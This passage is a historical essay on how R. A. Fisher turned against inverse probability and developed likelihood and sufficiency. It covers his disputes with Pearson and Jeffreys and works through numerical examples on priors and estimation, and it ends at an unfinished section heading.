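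They accepted Bayesian reasoning but wrote that "Bayes' Theorem must be based on experience." They accepted the uniform prior for proportions because they believed that all proportions had occurred about equally often in past experience. Their criticism also applied to Gosset, who had recommended a uniform prior for the standard deviation. In a footnote they pointed out that the standard deviation of people's heights could be almost any number if we could measure in light years or microns, but anyone who has measured people in inches knows that it lies between about 2.5 and 3.

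Aldrich thinks it was reasonable for Pearson and his co-authors to suppose that Fisher shared Gosset's view. Fisher had called his value the most probable one, and he had told Pearson that the criterion came from inverse probability. Writers in that tradition who didn't state a prior had usually assumed a uniform one. Fisher's value was also exactly the one that a uniform prior on ρ gives.

Fisher thought the reading was false because he had never assigned probabilities to ρ before seeing the data, and because his method, unlike a posterior mode, gives the same answer on every scale.

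### Two rejections and a reply

Relations between the two men got worse in other ways. Fisher submitted a paper on Mendelian inheritance to the Royal Society, and Pearson was one of the referees. According to Stigler, Pearson found Fisher's hypothesis of many unspecified hereditary traits unconvincing without evidence, but was not hostile. The Society discouraged the paper, and Fisher published it in Edinburgh in 1918 with financial help from his mentor Leonard Darwin, a son of Charles Darwin and president of the Eugenics Education Society. In 1919 Fisher turned down a post in Pearson's laboratory and went to the agricultural research station at Rothamsted.

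Pearson had meanwhile told Fisher, in a letter of 21 October 1918, that he disagreed with Fisher's criticism of Smith and wanted to keep the little space he had in *Biometrika* free from controversy. Pearson's side of the correspondence alone doesn't establish what he was rejecting. Edwards presumes that Fisher had finally written the defense Pearson had asked for, and that it is lost. Stigler doubts this, because he thinks Fisher had no good defense to offer until at least 1920. He suggests that Fisher may only have reminded Pearson of the old note, or commented on a newer paper by Smith.

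The rejection of August 1920 is better documented. Fisher had submitted a paper on the accuracy of correlations calculated from small samples, in which he also answered the Cooperative Study. Pearson blamed printing costs and wrote that he was "compelled to exclude all that I think erroneous on my own judgment". Fisher never sent *Biometrika* another paper.

Aldrich (2019), in *The Statistician and "the Stats"*, describes what happened to the manuscript next. Leonard Darwin, who was on the council of the Royal Statistical Society, asked about its journal. Major Greenwood, the Society's secretary, feared that many of the journal's readers could not follow so technical a paper. He offered to send it to Corrado Gini, who was starting the journal *Metron* in Italy, and suggested that Fisher put some sentences in a "less provocative way". Darwin also objected to the tone, complaining that Fisher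 had called someone's interpretation of his remarks "so erroneous" and had implied that his opponents had not read his paper. Fisher toned down the draft, and Gini published it in 1921.

Fisher's tone was still angry in the printed version. He denied that he had used Bayes's theorem and gave his best value a new name, the "optimum". He also pointed out that he would have found the same optimum if he had measured correlation on another scale, z, which stretches out the values near −1 and 1. If his result depended on correlations having occurred equally often in equal intervals of r, it would by the same reasoning depend on their having done so in equal intervals of z, and the two assumptions contradict each other. This is a good argument that his method does not contain any particular prior. It does not show that Pearson's group had miscalculated, because on the r scale the optimum still coincides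 with the peak of the posterior from a uniform prior.

Fisher also objected to the example of parents and children. Zabell quotes his complaint that a sample value of 0.600 "has its message so modified in transmission" that it comes out as 0.462, only 0.002 above the value assumed in advance. Fisher wrote that this result depended almost entirely on the "preconceived opinions of the computer", meaning the person doing the calculation. His numbers are right, but Soper and colleagues had said openly that their sample scarcely changed the earlier estimate, and they thought this was correct. If thousands of earlier observations place ρ close to 0.46, 25 new pairs should not change the estimate much.

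Pearson's group wanted the best estimate of ρ from everything biologists knew, while Fisher wanted to report the evidence from a single sample, "unbiassed by any a priori presuppositions". They agreed that nobody had grounds for a uniform prior on correlations, but Pearson would have replaced it with a prior based on past experience, whereas Fisher wanted a method that needed no prior.

But Fisher was also correcting himself. He wrote that people had confused "two radically distinct concepts" by calling both probability, and he proposed the word "likelihood" for one of them. In 1915 he had used "most probable" and "most likely" interchangeably. Aldrich reads the passage as tacit self-criticism in a paper where Fisher otherwise criticized others.

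### Why Fisher changed his mind

Fisher never explains, in the letters these historians quote, why he gave up inverse probability. The letters show that he still relied on it in June 1916, that Pearson then asked him to justify his method, and that Fisher was furious about the Cooperative Study by autumn 1920. The historians infer the connections between these events.

Aldrich thinks the Cooperative Study of 1917 led Fisher to address the prior. Neither the textbooks Fisher had learned from nor Pearson's letter mentioned it. Once Pearson's group had written a uniform prior into Fisher's equation, he had to accept it or explain how his method could do without one. His reply supports this account, since it ends with a note on "the confusion between Bayes' Rule and my method". He dated the paper October 1920, so we don't know how soon after 1917 he worked out his answer.

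Stigler (2006), in *How Ronald Fisher Became a Mathematical Statistician*, puts the decisive moment a year earlier, in Pearson's letter about Smith's paper. He argues that Fisher had never examined the case for his criterion until Pearson asked for it, and then found that he had none. Fisher kept the letter until he died, along with only a few others from those years. In 1919 he found the beginnings of an answer by accident. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had claimed that the average size of the deviations from the mean gives a better estimate of a normal curve's spread than the usual formula, which squares them. Fisher showed that Eddington's estimate was less accurate, and that it adds no information about the spread once the usual estimate is known. In 1922 he named this property of the usual estimate sufficiency and made it part of his new justification for maximum likelihood.

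This account fits the theory of 1922 well, because that theory does answer Pearson's question. But Stigler presents parts of it as speculation, and no reply from Fisher to the letter survives. When Fisher published his result about Eddington's estimate in 1920, he did not connect it with his absolute criterion, and Aldrich thinks the work was a separate project. Pearson's letter also can't by itself explain why Fisher turned against priors, since Pearson did not mention them. Fisher may have learned from it that he needed a better argument, but he could have looked for one while still believing in inverse probability.

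In his 1992 article, Zabell argued that Fisher's opposition to Bayesian methods arose "at least in part" from the break with Pearson, who advocated them. Fisher was still bitter in 1956, twenty years after Pearson's death, when he wrote that in controversy Pearson had been "without a sense of justice". Zabell also notes that Fisher illustrated his fiducial argument of 1930 with the correlation coefficient, although simpler examples were available, and concludes that Fisher had not forgotten the slight. But Fisher may have chosen it simply because the argument called for a statistic whose distribution depends on only one parameter, and he had found such a distribution himself in 1915.

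Fisher's main objection can't have come from animosity, because he had shown in 1912, before he had any quarrel with Pearson, that probabilities for a parameter depend on the scale used to express it. In *Fisher, Bayes, and Predictive Inference*, Zabell calls the criticism "ultimately grounded in principle" and only partly sharpened by hostility. The timing supports Zabell's view, since Fisher did not reject the principle of inverse probability outright until his much calmer paper of 1922.

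## Fisher's case against assumed priors, and the replies

Fisher put his objections to assumed priors in a note at the end of *On the "Probable Error" of a Coefficient of Correlation* (Fisher, 1921), in a few pages of the 1922 paper, and in the 1930 paper that introduced the fiducial argument. He tended not to distinguish them, but they do not all lead to the same conclusion. Three are objections to the uniform prior and to the rule of adopting it when we know nothing. The fourth is based on the meaning of probability and, if sound, rules out any prior that does not describe actual frequencies.

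### Exact knowledge from ignorance

In 1922 Fisher called Bayes's postulate of a uniform prior "extremely arbitrary". His first complaint was that it extracts "a vitally important piece of knowledge" from "an assumption of complete ignorance". Suppose we know nothing about p, the proportion of a batch of seeds that would germinate. If we adopt a uniform prior, we are claiming that p has a probability of exactly 0.01 of lying between 0.30 and 0.31, and the same probability of lying in any other interval of that length.

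If the prior is a claim about frequencies, Fisher was plainly right. We can't learn that p lies between 0.30 and 0.31 in one batch out of every hundred from the fact that we have never examined a batch. But for someone who takes probability to be a degree of belief, a uniform prior describes a state of mind rather than how batches vary, and the question is whether it describes ignorance correctly.

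The best argument for a uniform prior is in Bayes's scholium, which assumes that all possible counts of successes in n trials are equally probable, whatever n is. The probability of n successes in n trials is then 1/(n + 1), and only a uniform distribution of p, the chance of success on each trial, gives this value for every n. Aldrich notes that Fisher mentioned the scholium but never described its argument.

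Its weak point is the choice of counts. Two trials have three possible counts of successes but four possible sequences: two successes, a success then a failure, a failure then a success, and two failures. If we are ignorant, we could just as well give the four sequences equal probability. But someone who did this for sequences of every length would never learn from the results, because after a hundred successes in a row, the probability of another would still be 1/2. That is a good reason to prefer the counts, but it comes from wanting to learn from experience, not from ignorance.

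In his 1920 paper "The Fundamental Problem of Practical Statistics", Karl Pearson claimed that Laplace's formula did not depend on a uniform prior for the unknown chance, and that any continuous prior would do. This is false as it stands. Suppose a gardener starts with the prior density 2(1 − p) for the chance p that a seed germinates, and then sees two seeds out of three germinate. The probability that the next seed will germinate is then 1/2, whereas Laplace's rule gives 3/5. Edgeworth and the mathematician William Burnside both challenged Pearson's claim. Fisher used it in 1922 as an example of the "anomalous state" of statistics, and quoted another eminent statistician, presumably Edgeworth, who had said that the proof rested on a "hardly supposable" relation.

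Pearson had shown, however, that Bayes's table need not be level, as Zabell explains. Suppose the table slopes, so that balls tend to stop toward the left. The first ball's resting place is then no longer uniformly distributed. But if the later throws are made on the same sloping table, the n + 1 resting places are still equally likely to come in any order. Every count of successes therefore still has probability 1/(n + 1), and the chance that a ball stops to the left of the line is still uniform between 0 and 1. This does not establish that a batch of seeds gets its p from anything like a table. Pearson later recognized that this was a separate claim, and thanked a colleague, Ethel Newbold, for the insight.

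### The change of scale

Fisher added that the uniform prior was "not even a unique solution". In 1912 he had used a change of scale to show that P could not be a probability distribution, and he now used one against the prior itself. Instead of p, he wrote, we might have used a quantity θ defined by

sin θ = 2p − 1

As θ goes from −90° to 90°, p goes from 0 to 1, and each value of p corresponds to exactly one value of θ. Anyone ignorant of p is therefore equally ignorant of θ. If ignorance of p justifies a uniform prior for p, then ignorance of θ justifies a uniform prior for θ. But these are different priors, so ignorance can't justify either.

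When p is 0.1, sin θ is −0.8 and θ is about −53.1°, so the values of p below 0.1 take up the first 36.9° of a 180° scale. A uniform prior for θ gives them a probability of 36.9/180, or about 0.205, while a uniform prior for p gives them 0.10. In the middle of the range, the uniform prior for θ gives the lower probability. The values of p from 0.5 to 0.6 take up only 11.5°, which gives them a probability of 0.064 instead of 0.10.

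For the general formula, we differentiate Fisher's equation, which gives dp = ½ cos θ dθ. Since cos θ equals 2√(p(1 − p)), a uniform density for θ becomes, on the scale of p,

1 / [π√(p(1 − p))]

This density is lowest at p = 1/2 and rises without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. Conversely, a uniform prior for p gives θ a density of ½ cos θ. Fisher remarked that the arbitrariness of the uniform prior for p is "fully apparent when we use any variable other than p".

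After x successes and y failures in n trials, the posterior is proportional to pˣ(1 − p)ʸ under the first prior. Under the second, each exponent is ½ less. The posterior means are (x + 1)/(n + 2) and (x + ½)/(n + 1), respectively.

| | Uniform prior for p | Uniform prior for θ |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that p is below 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.205 |
| Posterior mean of p after 0 successes in 10 trials | 1/12, or 0.083 | 1/22, or 0.045 |
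| Posterior mean of p after 300 successes in 1,000 trials | 0.3004 | 0.3002 |
| Posterior mean of p after 0 successes in 1,000 trials | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |

Fisher's own method gives the same answer on both scales. Maximizing the likelihood over θ gives sin θ = (x − y)/n, which converts back to p = x/n, the observed proportion.

The objection was not new. Zabell found it in the work of the German physiologist Johannes von Kries, who published a book on the principles of probability in 1886. Von Kries compared the specific weight of a substance with its specific volume, which is one divided by the other. Suppose we know only that a cubic centimeter of the substance weighs between 1 and 3 grams. A uniform prior for the weight gives a probability of 1/2 that it is under 2 grams. But we could equally well assume a uniform prior for the volume of a gram, which must be between 1/3 and 1 cubic centimeter.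 A weight under 2 grams per cubic centimeter means a volume over 1/2 cubic centimeter per gram, which now has a probability of 3/4. Von Kries concluded that the assumption of equal probability was indeterminate. The same problem arises with other pairs of quantities, such as the length of a pendulum and the time it takes to swing.

Edgeworth made the same point about the normal curve in 1908. A uniform prior for the precision, h, is inconsistent with a uniform prior for 1/h. Aldrich notes that Edgeworth did not think the objection fatal. For large samples, it often isn't. With 300 successes in 1,000 trials, the two priors give estimates that differ by only 0.0002, far less than the uncertainty remaining after the data are taken into account.

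Fisher answered this defense in a 1934 paper quoted by Stigler. He wrote that if the only justification for a particular prior is that it makes no difference whether it is right, "we may well ask what the expression is doing in our reasoning at all". He thought it more natural to conclude that we could draw valid conclusions from the data alone. Savage remembered this argument and wrote to Fisher about it in the 1950s, but Fisher replied that he could never have said such a thing. After another statistician found the passage, Savage explained his objection to it. The influence of the prior does fade as data accumulate, but how fast it fades depends on the prior. For example, Savage firmly believed that extrasensory perception did not exist, so it would take a tremendous amount of evidence to persuade him that it did.

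The last row of the table supports Savage. After a thousand trials without a success, one estimate is still about twice the other, and the ratio will stay about the same however many more trials pass without one. The difference is tiny in absolute terms, but if p is the chance that a dam fails in a given year, an engineer would care about a factor of two.

In 1930 Fisher explained why the inverse method had given astronomers such good results despite these objections. They assumed a uniform prior and then took the highest point of the posterior. Both steps are arbitrary because they depend on the scale chosen for the parameter, but their effects cancel, leaving the value that maximizes the likelihood. Fisher added that if the posterior had been a real distribution, its mean or median would have been a better choice.

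The scale objection refutes the idea that ignorance alone picks out a uniform prior, but it doesn't count against a prior that someone has a reason for. In the same paper, Fisher pointed out that if we know the distribution of some men's times over 100 yards, we can work out the distribution of their speeds. The second distribution has a different shape, but nobody finds this paradoxical. Similarly, a gardener with reason to expect poor seed can convert the density 2(1 − p) to the scale of θ without changing the probability of any set of batches.

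### Irrelevant distinctions

For cases with only a few hypotheses, Fisher's 1922 paper contains a similar argument against the ratio rule, which he called the principle of inverse probability. Suppose hypothesis X can be true in two ways that make no difference to the observation. If we list them as two hypotheses, X₁ and X₂, the rule gives each the probability it gave X, so odds of x to y become 2x to y.

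In the earlier example of the two urns, the rule makes urn A more probable than urn B by 3 to 2 after one white ball. If we then learn that urn A has a label, which may be red or blue, there are three hypotheses: urn A with a red label, urn A with a blue label, and urn B. The rule gives them probabilities in the ratio 3 : 3 : 2, so urn A is now more probable than urn B by 3 to 1. Its probability has risen from 3/5 to 3/4 because of a label that has nothing to do with the balls.

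A defender of priors can easily reply that the probability of urn A is the sum of the probabilities of its two versions. Somebody who thought the urns equally probable before hearing about the label should divide urn A's 1/2 between red and blue, and leave urn B's 1/2 unchanged. The odds after the white ball are then still 3 to 2. So the argument doesn't affect anyone who already has a probability for each urn, but it is a problem for someone who gives equal probabilities to whatever cases are listed, because that person needs a way to decide which list is right. Fisher wrote that nobody had suggested a criterion for separating the irrelevant distinctions from the relevant ones.

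The choice between p and θ is the same problem with infinitely many cases. A uniform prior treats equal steps along a scale as the equally probable cases, and each scale divides the range into different steps. Some of the rule's critics were sympathetic to inverse probability. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, notes that Keynes, who gave the rule its modern name, the "principle of indifference", was among those who criticized it heavily.

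### Probability as a ratio of frequencies

Fisher's remaining argument applies to any assumed prior, so a Bayesian cannot answer it, as they could the earlier ones, by giving up uniform priors. He held that a probability is a ratio of frequencies in some population. The gardener who sees two seeds out of three germinate, and starts from a uniform prior, finds a probability of 69% that p is more than one half. On Fisher's definition, this has to mean that among all the batches from which a sample of three would give two successes, 69% have a p of more than one half. To know that, the gardener would have to know how p varies from batch to batch. But there is only one batch, and testing more of its seeds would give a better estimate of its own p without showing how p varies among other batches.

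In his 1921 note, Fisher wrote that the problem was "indeterminate without knowing the statistical mechanism" that produces the different values, and that no number of samples from a single population could settle it. By 1922 he had concluded that we can't learn from a sample "anything about the probability that p should lie between any named values". In 1930 he wrote that if we knew our population had itself been drawn at random from a "super-population" with known frequencies, we could calculate the posterior by "a perfectly direct argument". People who use the inverse argument admit that they don't know these frequencies, then assume they are constant because of that ignorance. Fisher called this choice "just as arbitrary as any other could be".

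If the argument is sound, it excludes far more than the uniform prior. It would also exclude a gardener's hunch that the seed is poor, even if that hunch has worked well in the past, an expert's carefully considered opinion, and a mathematician's prior that is the same on every scale. But it does not so easily exclude the prior for parents and children that Fisher had dismissed in 1921, since Pearson's group had taken it from measured correlations.

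The obvious reply is to reject the definition, since we can have a degree of belief about a single batch of seeds without any population of batches. Aldrich comments that Fisher knew two definitions of probability, a right one and a wrong one, and thought the right one did not need much examination and the wrong one did not deserve it. Fisher did complain that Laplace's definition rests on judgment, because we have to know which cases are "equally possible" before we can call them equally probable. But someone who thinks probabilities are judgments is unlikely to see this as an objection.

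Fisher's own populations were usually infinite, such as all the tosses a coin could ever produce, and nobody has observed one. A Bayesian could therefore ask why Fisher may imagine an endless series of tosses when a Bayesian may not imagine an endless series of batches. Fisher's 1921 note contains the beginnings of an answer. Each toss is a sample from the imagined series of tosses, so we can learn about that series by tossing the coin, but we learn almost nothing about an imagined series of batches from a single batch. This difference is a reason to distrust priors that describe imaginary frequencies, but not a reason to reject degrees of belief.

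Fisher accepted that belief comes in degrees. In a 1922 footnote he allowed that likelihood might, in an important class of cases, measure "the degree of our rational belief in a conclusion". He objected that Keynes had "somewhat arbitrarily" forced degrees of belief to obey the addition rule of probability. The disagreement is therefore about whether rational degrees of belief must behave like probabilities. Savage later argued that they must, in which case anyone with opinions about p has a prior for it, even without frequencies to support it. Fisher assumed that degrees of belief need not behave this way, and his argument against priors without frequencies depends on that assumption.

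Fisher thought Laplace and Gauss had accepted inverse probability because they saw that science draws uncertain conclusions from observation. Many uncertain judgments can be expressed exactly as probabilities, so they supposed that these conclusions could be too. In 1930 Fisher thought this mistake had been almost unavoidable, because no other mathematics of uncertainty existed. He also recognized that rejecting inverse probability without replacing it seemed to imply "the staggering falsity" that observations can teach us nothing about a parameter. He thought inverse probability had survived for so long because its critics had offered no alternative.

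### The exchange with Jeffreys

Between 1932 and 1934 Fisher argued these questions in print with Harold Jeffreys, who thought that rational beliefs were probabilities. Howie (2002), in *The Fisher–Jeffreys Exchange, 1932–1934*, traces the dispute to Jeffreys's work on earthquakes. Jeffreys wanted to study the Earth's interior using the travel times of earthquake waves, but scientists thought the published averages might be wrong by as much as 30 seconds. He began to apply inverse probability directly to such data, which required a prior for the size of the errors.

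Fisher (1933) states the problem for a normal curve with mean μ and precision h, or equivalently standard deviation σ. Jeffreys proposed a prior proportional to 1/σ for a σ about which we know nothing. This gives equal probability to equal ratios, so σ is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 seconds as between 10 and 20. Equal ratios of σ are also equal ratios of h and of the variance, so the prior has the same form for all three, which partly avoids the scale objection. A drawback is that the total probability is infinite.

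Jeffreys supported his prior for σ with an argument about three measurements. Before we make any of them, each is equally likely to be the middle one, so the probability that the third will fall between the first two is 1/3. Suppose the first two then differ by 5 seconds. If we know nothing about μ or σ, we can't tell whether that is a large or small gap for measurements of this kind. Jeffreys concluded that the probability for the third should still be 1/3, whatever the gap. Combining a uniform prior for μ with his prior for σ gives exactly this result.

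Fisher answered that the 1/3 holds for sets of three measurements in general, not for a given pair. Suppose σ is 1 second. If the first two measurements fall a tenth of a second on either side of the true value, the third will land between them about 8% of the time. If they fall a whole second on either side, the third will land between them about 68% of the time. The average over all pairs is 1/3 whatever the value of σ, so we can't use it to choose a prior.

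Both men were right about their own question. Fisher's 8% and 68% are frequencies in a population whose σ is fixed. Jeffreys wanted to know what a person who has seen two measurements and does not know σ should expect, and the 8% and 68% are not available to that person. In his reply, *Probability, statistics, and the theory of errors* (Jeffreys, 1933), he wrote that he and Fisher "seem to agree on the formal correctness of each other's mathematical development", given each man's initial assumptions. The mathematician Edmund Whittaker, in his referee's report of March 1933, recommended that the Royal Society print this reply. But he did not think the controversy would get any further without an outside arbiter, and he wanted the Society to tell the two men that it would take no more papers on the subject. The Society printed one more paper from each of them in 1934.

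They still disagreed the following year, when Jeffreys asked Fisher where he had found the idea that inverse probability requires a population of populations. Fisher replied by quoting Bayes's description of the table, on which the throw of the first ball selects the population from which the later throws are samples. This was a fair account of Bayes's example, but Jeffreys was defending a theory that requires no such throw, and Aldrich reports that Jeffreys was not convinced. They argued about it again in letters in 1938.

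Lane (1980), in *Fisher, Jeffreys, and the Nature of Probability*, thinks the exchange shows which parts of Bayesian theory Fisher rejected and which he "simply failed to comprehend". Fisher seems to have misunderstood the argument about three measurements, because he refuted it as a claim about frequencies, which Jeffreys had not intended. Lane also finds that Fisher later moved closer to some views he had dismissed when Jeffreys put them forward. According to a story Zabell repeats from the geophysicist S. K. Runcorn, who knew Fisher at his Cambridge college, Fisher once told Jeffreys that he agreed with him more than with Neyman's school, and Jeffreys replied, "Yes, we are closer in our approach."

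### Jeffreys's invariant prior

The dispute also influenced Jeffreys, who until then had mostly written about probability as a basis for scientific reasoning and had reworked the astronomers' theory of errors. *The Statistical Education of Harold Jeffreys* (Aldrich, 2005) describes how he went on to produce a full Bayesian treatment of statistics, *Theory of Probability* (Jeffreys, 1939). In its preface he answered the frequency argument by maintaining that the common-sense notion of probability is "capable of precise and consistent treatment". He still needed an answer to the argument from scale, since a prior proportional to 1/σ does not help with a proportion or a correlation.

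Jeffreys (1946), in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*, offered a general rule for choosing a prior. For a proportion p, the rule makes the prior density inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the observed proportion. In a hundred trials, that standard deviation is 0.05 if p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 if p is 0.01, so a difference of 0.01 in p is hard to detect near the middle of the range and fairly easy to detect near the end. The rule therefore gives equal probability to steps that are equally hard to detect. Changing the scale stretches or shrinks the standard deviation in the same proportion as the steps around it, so each step keeps its probability and the rule gives the same prior on every scale.

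The standard deviation of the observed proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), so the prior density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). A uniform prior for Fisher's θ gives the same density. The standard deviation is roughly constant on the θ scale, which may be why Fisher had thought θ a more suitable variable than p for some purposes. He had made up this prior in 1922 to show that one uniform prior was as good as another, but a Bayesian could single it out by a rule.

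Whittaker also refereed this paper. His 1945 report contains no definite recommendation. He was not greatly impressed, though he admitted that he did not know enough about the subject.

Jeffreys's rule answers the argument from scale, because everyone who uses it gets the same prior. But that prior may not represent ignorance. It gives a probability of 0.205 to values of p below 0.1, and it is hard to see why a person who knew nothing should believe that. It also depends on how the gardener plans to collect the data, even though those plans have no bearing on the quality of the seed. If the gardener decides to go on planting until a fixed number of seeds have germinated, the same rule gives a density proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)), which gives much more weight to small values of p.

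Martin's account of what Jeffreys was trying to do makes this less damaging. He thinks Jeffreys had given up on describing ignorance and was looking for a default, a prior that people could justify on other grounds and use when none of the possible values needed special attention. Later work has shown that posteriors from Jeffreys's priors behave very well in large samples. But statisticians have proposed many other defaults, and according to Martin they still don't agree on which is right, if any is. Fisher could have rejected all of them without comparing them, because a default prior is meant for cases where we have no frequencies to go on.

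## Likelihood and sampling distributions in place of a posterior

Between 1920 and 1925 Fisher worked out two ways of learning about a parameter without a posterior distribution. One was likelihood, which compares possible values of the parameter by how probable each makes the observed data. The other was to judge a method of estimation by how much its results would vary across many samples from the same population. Although the two serve different purposes, Fisher often used them together, and in large samples they give nearly the same results.

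### Likelihood

In 1921 Fisher wrote that we can discuss the probability of things we might observe, given a hypothesis, but can find only the likelihood of the hypothesis itself. He defined the likelihood of a population correlation ρ as a quantity proportional to the probability that a population with that ρ would yield the observed sample correlation, r. In 1922 he replaced r in the definition with "the totality of observations". This returned to the form in which he had first used his criterion in 1912, and Aldrich notes that Fisher never discussed why he had changed his mind.

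The gardener plants three seeds and sees two germinate. If three quarters of the batch would germinate, exactly two seeds in a sample of three will germinate 27 times in 64. If only a quarter would, this will happen 9 times in 64. So p = 3/4 has three times the likelihood of p = 1/4. Fisher meant only that the first value "would yield the observed result three times as frequently" as the second, not that it is three times as probable.

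Likelihoods can't be added the way probabilities of exclusive events can. Two successes in three trials have probability 9/64 if p is 1/4 and 27/64 if p is 3/4. Adding these to get the likelihood that p is either 1/4 or 3/4 would give 36/64, which is higher than the probability of the result under either value. If p is one of the two, the probability of the result lies somewhere between 9/64 and 27/64, and to find it we would need to know how often p takes each value, which would be a prior. In 1930 Fisher compared the likelihood of "A or B" to "the stature of Jackson or Johnson", which nobody can state without knowing which man is meant.

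A range of values raises the same difficulty. It contains infinitely many values of p, so their likelihoods add up to infinity. We could measure the area under the likelihood curve instead, but Fisher had pointed out in 1912 that such areas depend on the scale we use for p. If we plot the gardener's likelihood against p, 11/16 of the area lies to the right of p = 1/2. If we plot it against p², the share is 13/16.

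Since only the ratios of likelihoods have meaning, Fisher suggested giving the highest likelihood the value one and measuring the others against it. For the gardener, the likelihood is highest at p = 2/3. The relative likelihood of 1/2 is then 0.84 and that of 1/4 is 0.32, so Fisher would not have called 1/2 an unlikely value. He also reinterpreted the "probable error" that scientists attached to their estimates. Many took it to mean that the true value had an even chance of lying within that distance of the estimate. Fisher replied that, when the sampling curve is normal, these limits enclose the values whose likelihood is at least 0.80 of the maximum, and that we can learn nothing about probability from them.

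Fisher still wanted likelihood to guide belief. In his 1925 textbook he thought it suitable for measuring "our order of preference among different possible populations", and in 1930 he called it as much a measure of rational belief as probability. On this view, probability applies when we are uncertain about a sample from a known population, and likelihood applies when we have the sample and are uncertain which population it came from.

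But likelihood gives us less than a posterior does. A gardener who asks whether more than half the batch would germinate gets no number, because "more than half" is a range and likelihood applies only to single values. A hypothesis can also have a high likelihood without being believable. If we draw the ace of spades from a deck, the hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of spades has 52 times the likelihood of the hypothesis that the deck is ordinary. Hardly anyone would believe it, because we know that such decks are very rare. A Bayesian puts this knowledge into the prior. Fisher deliberately left it out, but anyone deciding what to believe about the deck still needs it.

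### Eddington's estimate

Knowing which value has the highest likelihood does not tell us how far to rely on it. Fisher wrote in 1922 that how far we rely on an estimate must depend on how it varies among samples from the same population. He had been studying such variation since 1919, when he checked Eddington's claim that we should estimate the spread of a normal curve from the average size of the deviations rather than from their squares.

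For the measurements 4, 6 and 8, the absolute deviations from the average are 2, 0 and 2, and their mean is 4/3. In a normal distribution the standard deviation is √(π/2), or about 1.25, times the mean absolute deviation, so Eddington's estimate is 1.67. The usual estimate is the square root of 8/3, or 1.63. Either formula would give the right answer if applied to the whole population. Fisher compared how much they vary from sample to sample, and found that in large samples the variance of Eddington's estimate is 14% greater. An astronomer who uses it therefore needs 114 observations to match the usual formula with 100. Gauss had already found this in 1816, and at least one textbook repeated it. Eddington agreed in a letter of July 1919 that he had been wrong.

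Stigler thinks Fisher's next step was the decisive one. Fisher wondered whether some combination of the two estimates, such as their average, might be better than the usual one alone. For samples of four, he worked out how Eddington's estimate varies among samples that share the same value of the usual estimate. To his surprise, the answer did not involve the true standard deviation.

We can see why with the sort of geometry Fisher had used for the correlation coefficient. We treat the deviations in a sample as the coordinates of a point, so the sum of their squares determines the point's distance from the origin. For a normal population, points at a given distance are equally likely to lie in any direction the deviations allow, whatever the population's spread. Once we know the distance, Eddington's estimate depends only on the direction, so we can learn nothing more about the spread from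 it. But someone who knows only Eddington's estimate can still learn something about the spread from the usual one.

In the simpler case of the three seeds, two successes and a failure can come in three orders, each with probability p²(1 − p). Given two successes, each order therefore has probability 1/3 whatever p is, so the order doesn't help us estimate p. The number of successes is a *sufficient statistic*, which means that once we know it, we can learn nothing more about p from any other quantity calculated from the sample.

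### The program of 1922

Fisher began his 1922 paper by defining the purpose of statistics as "the reduction of data". A mass of figures is too much to take in, so the statistician replaces it with a few numbers that preserve as much of the relevant information as possible. To decide what is relevant, the statistician treats the data as a random sample from a hypothetical infinite population described by a few parameters.

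Fisher thought inverse probability had survived mainly because people used the same word, such as "mean", for the true value and its estimate. So he called the true value a parameter and the estimate a statistic. Karl Pearson still objected to the singular "statistic" in 1936, asking whether other sciences would now have to speak of "a mathematic" and "a physic".

Fisher left the choice of the population's mathematical form to the practical statistician, who would go by experience and by which curves were manageable. A Bayesian might ask why judgment is acceptable in choosing a curve but not in choosing a prior. A partial answer in Fisher's paper is that we can test a curve against the sample and reject it if it fits badly. A gardener with a single batch of seeds has no comparable way to test a prior for p.

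Once the form is settled, the problem is to find good estimates, for which Fisher proposed three criteria. *Consistency* requires that a statistic equal the parameter when calculated from the whole population. Both estimates of the standard deviation meet this criterion, so it is a weak one.

*Efficiency* measures how accurate an estimate is in large samples, relative to the best available. An estimate with twice the probable error of the best one needs four times as many observations to be equally accurate, so its efficiency is 25%. Fisher used this criterion against Pearson's method of moments. He calculated how efficiently the method estimates the constant that governs the shape of Pearson's Type III curves, a family of skewed curves. The efficiency is about 27% when the constant is 5 and under 3% when it is 1, and it does not reach 80% until the constant is above 38, when the curve is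 close to normal.

In another example, we draw lines at random through a point one unit away from a long straight line and record where they cross it. We want to estimate m, the position on the line directly opposite the point. The crossings cluster around m, but some are so far away that the usual estimate, the average, is no more accurate with 100 crossings than with one. The median, the middle value, works well. Its standard error for n crossings is π/(2√n), or about 0.16 for 100 crossings.

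*Sufficiency* was the strongest criterion, and Fisher proved that it implies efficiency. Suppose that in large samples a sufficient statistic T and a rival U both follow normal curves centered on the parameter θ, with standard deviations s and u, and let r be the correlation between them. Among samples with the same T, the average value of U is

θ + r(u/s)(T − θ)

If T is sufficient, this average can't depend on θ, so r(u/s) must equal 1, and s = ru. Since r is at most 1, T is at least as accurate as the other statistic, whose efficiency is s²/u², or r². For Eddington's estimate, the efficiency is about 88%.

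Fisher now needed a method that would find sufficient statistics, and he believed that maximum likelihood always did. He admitted he was not satisfied with the rigor of his proof, and invited pure mathematicians to help. Stigler sees this belief as Fisher's answer to Pearson's 1916 challenge. The maximum likelihood might be tiny, but if it always led to a sufficient statistic, it would also give the most accurate estimate in large samples.

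The belief was false. Fisher's argument supports only the claim that if a sufficient statistic exists, the likelihood depends on the data only through that statistic, so the maximum likelihood estimate does too. But often no single number is sufficient, as with the randomly drawn lines in Fisher's example. Suppose two lines cross at −0.1 and 0.1. The likelihood of m is then highest at 0, and at m = 1 it is only 26% of the maximum. If they cross at −1 and 1, the likelihood is still highest at 0, but at m = 1 it is 80% of the maximum. The two samples give the same estimate but very different evidence about m, so the estimate has lost some of the information.

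The likelihood function as a whole loses no information. Savage (1976), in *On Rereading R. A. Fisher*, credits Fisher with apparently discovering that it is always sufficient and that we can recover it from any other sufficient statistic. By 1925 Fisher also had a more secure argument for the maximum likelihood estimate, which Efron (1998) summarizes in *R. A. Fisher in the 21st Century*. In large samples, no other reasonable estimate has a smaller variance, and in small samples the maximum likelihood estimate loses less information than other estimates that are equally good in large ones. Efron dates the maturity of statistics as a discipline to that year, because Fisher had provided a standard for the best possible estimate without using Bayes's theorem. According to Efron, Savage was less impressed by the result for small samples and wondered why anyone should care how much information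 a single estimate contains.

### Where likelihood and sampling part ways

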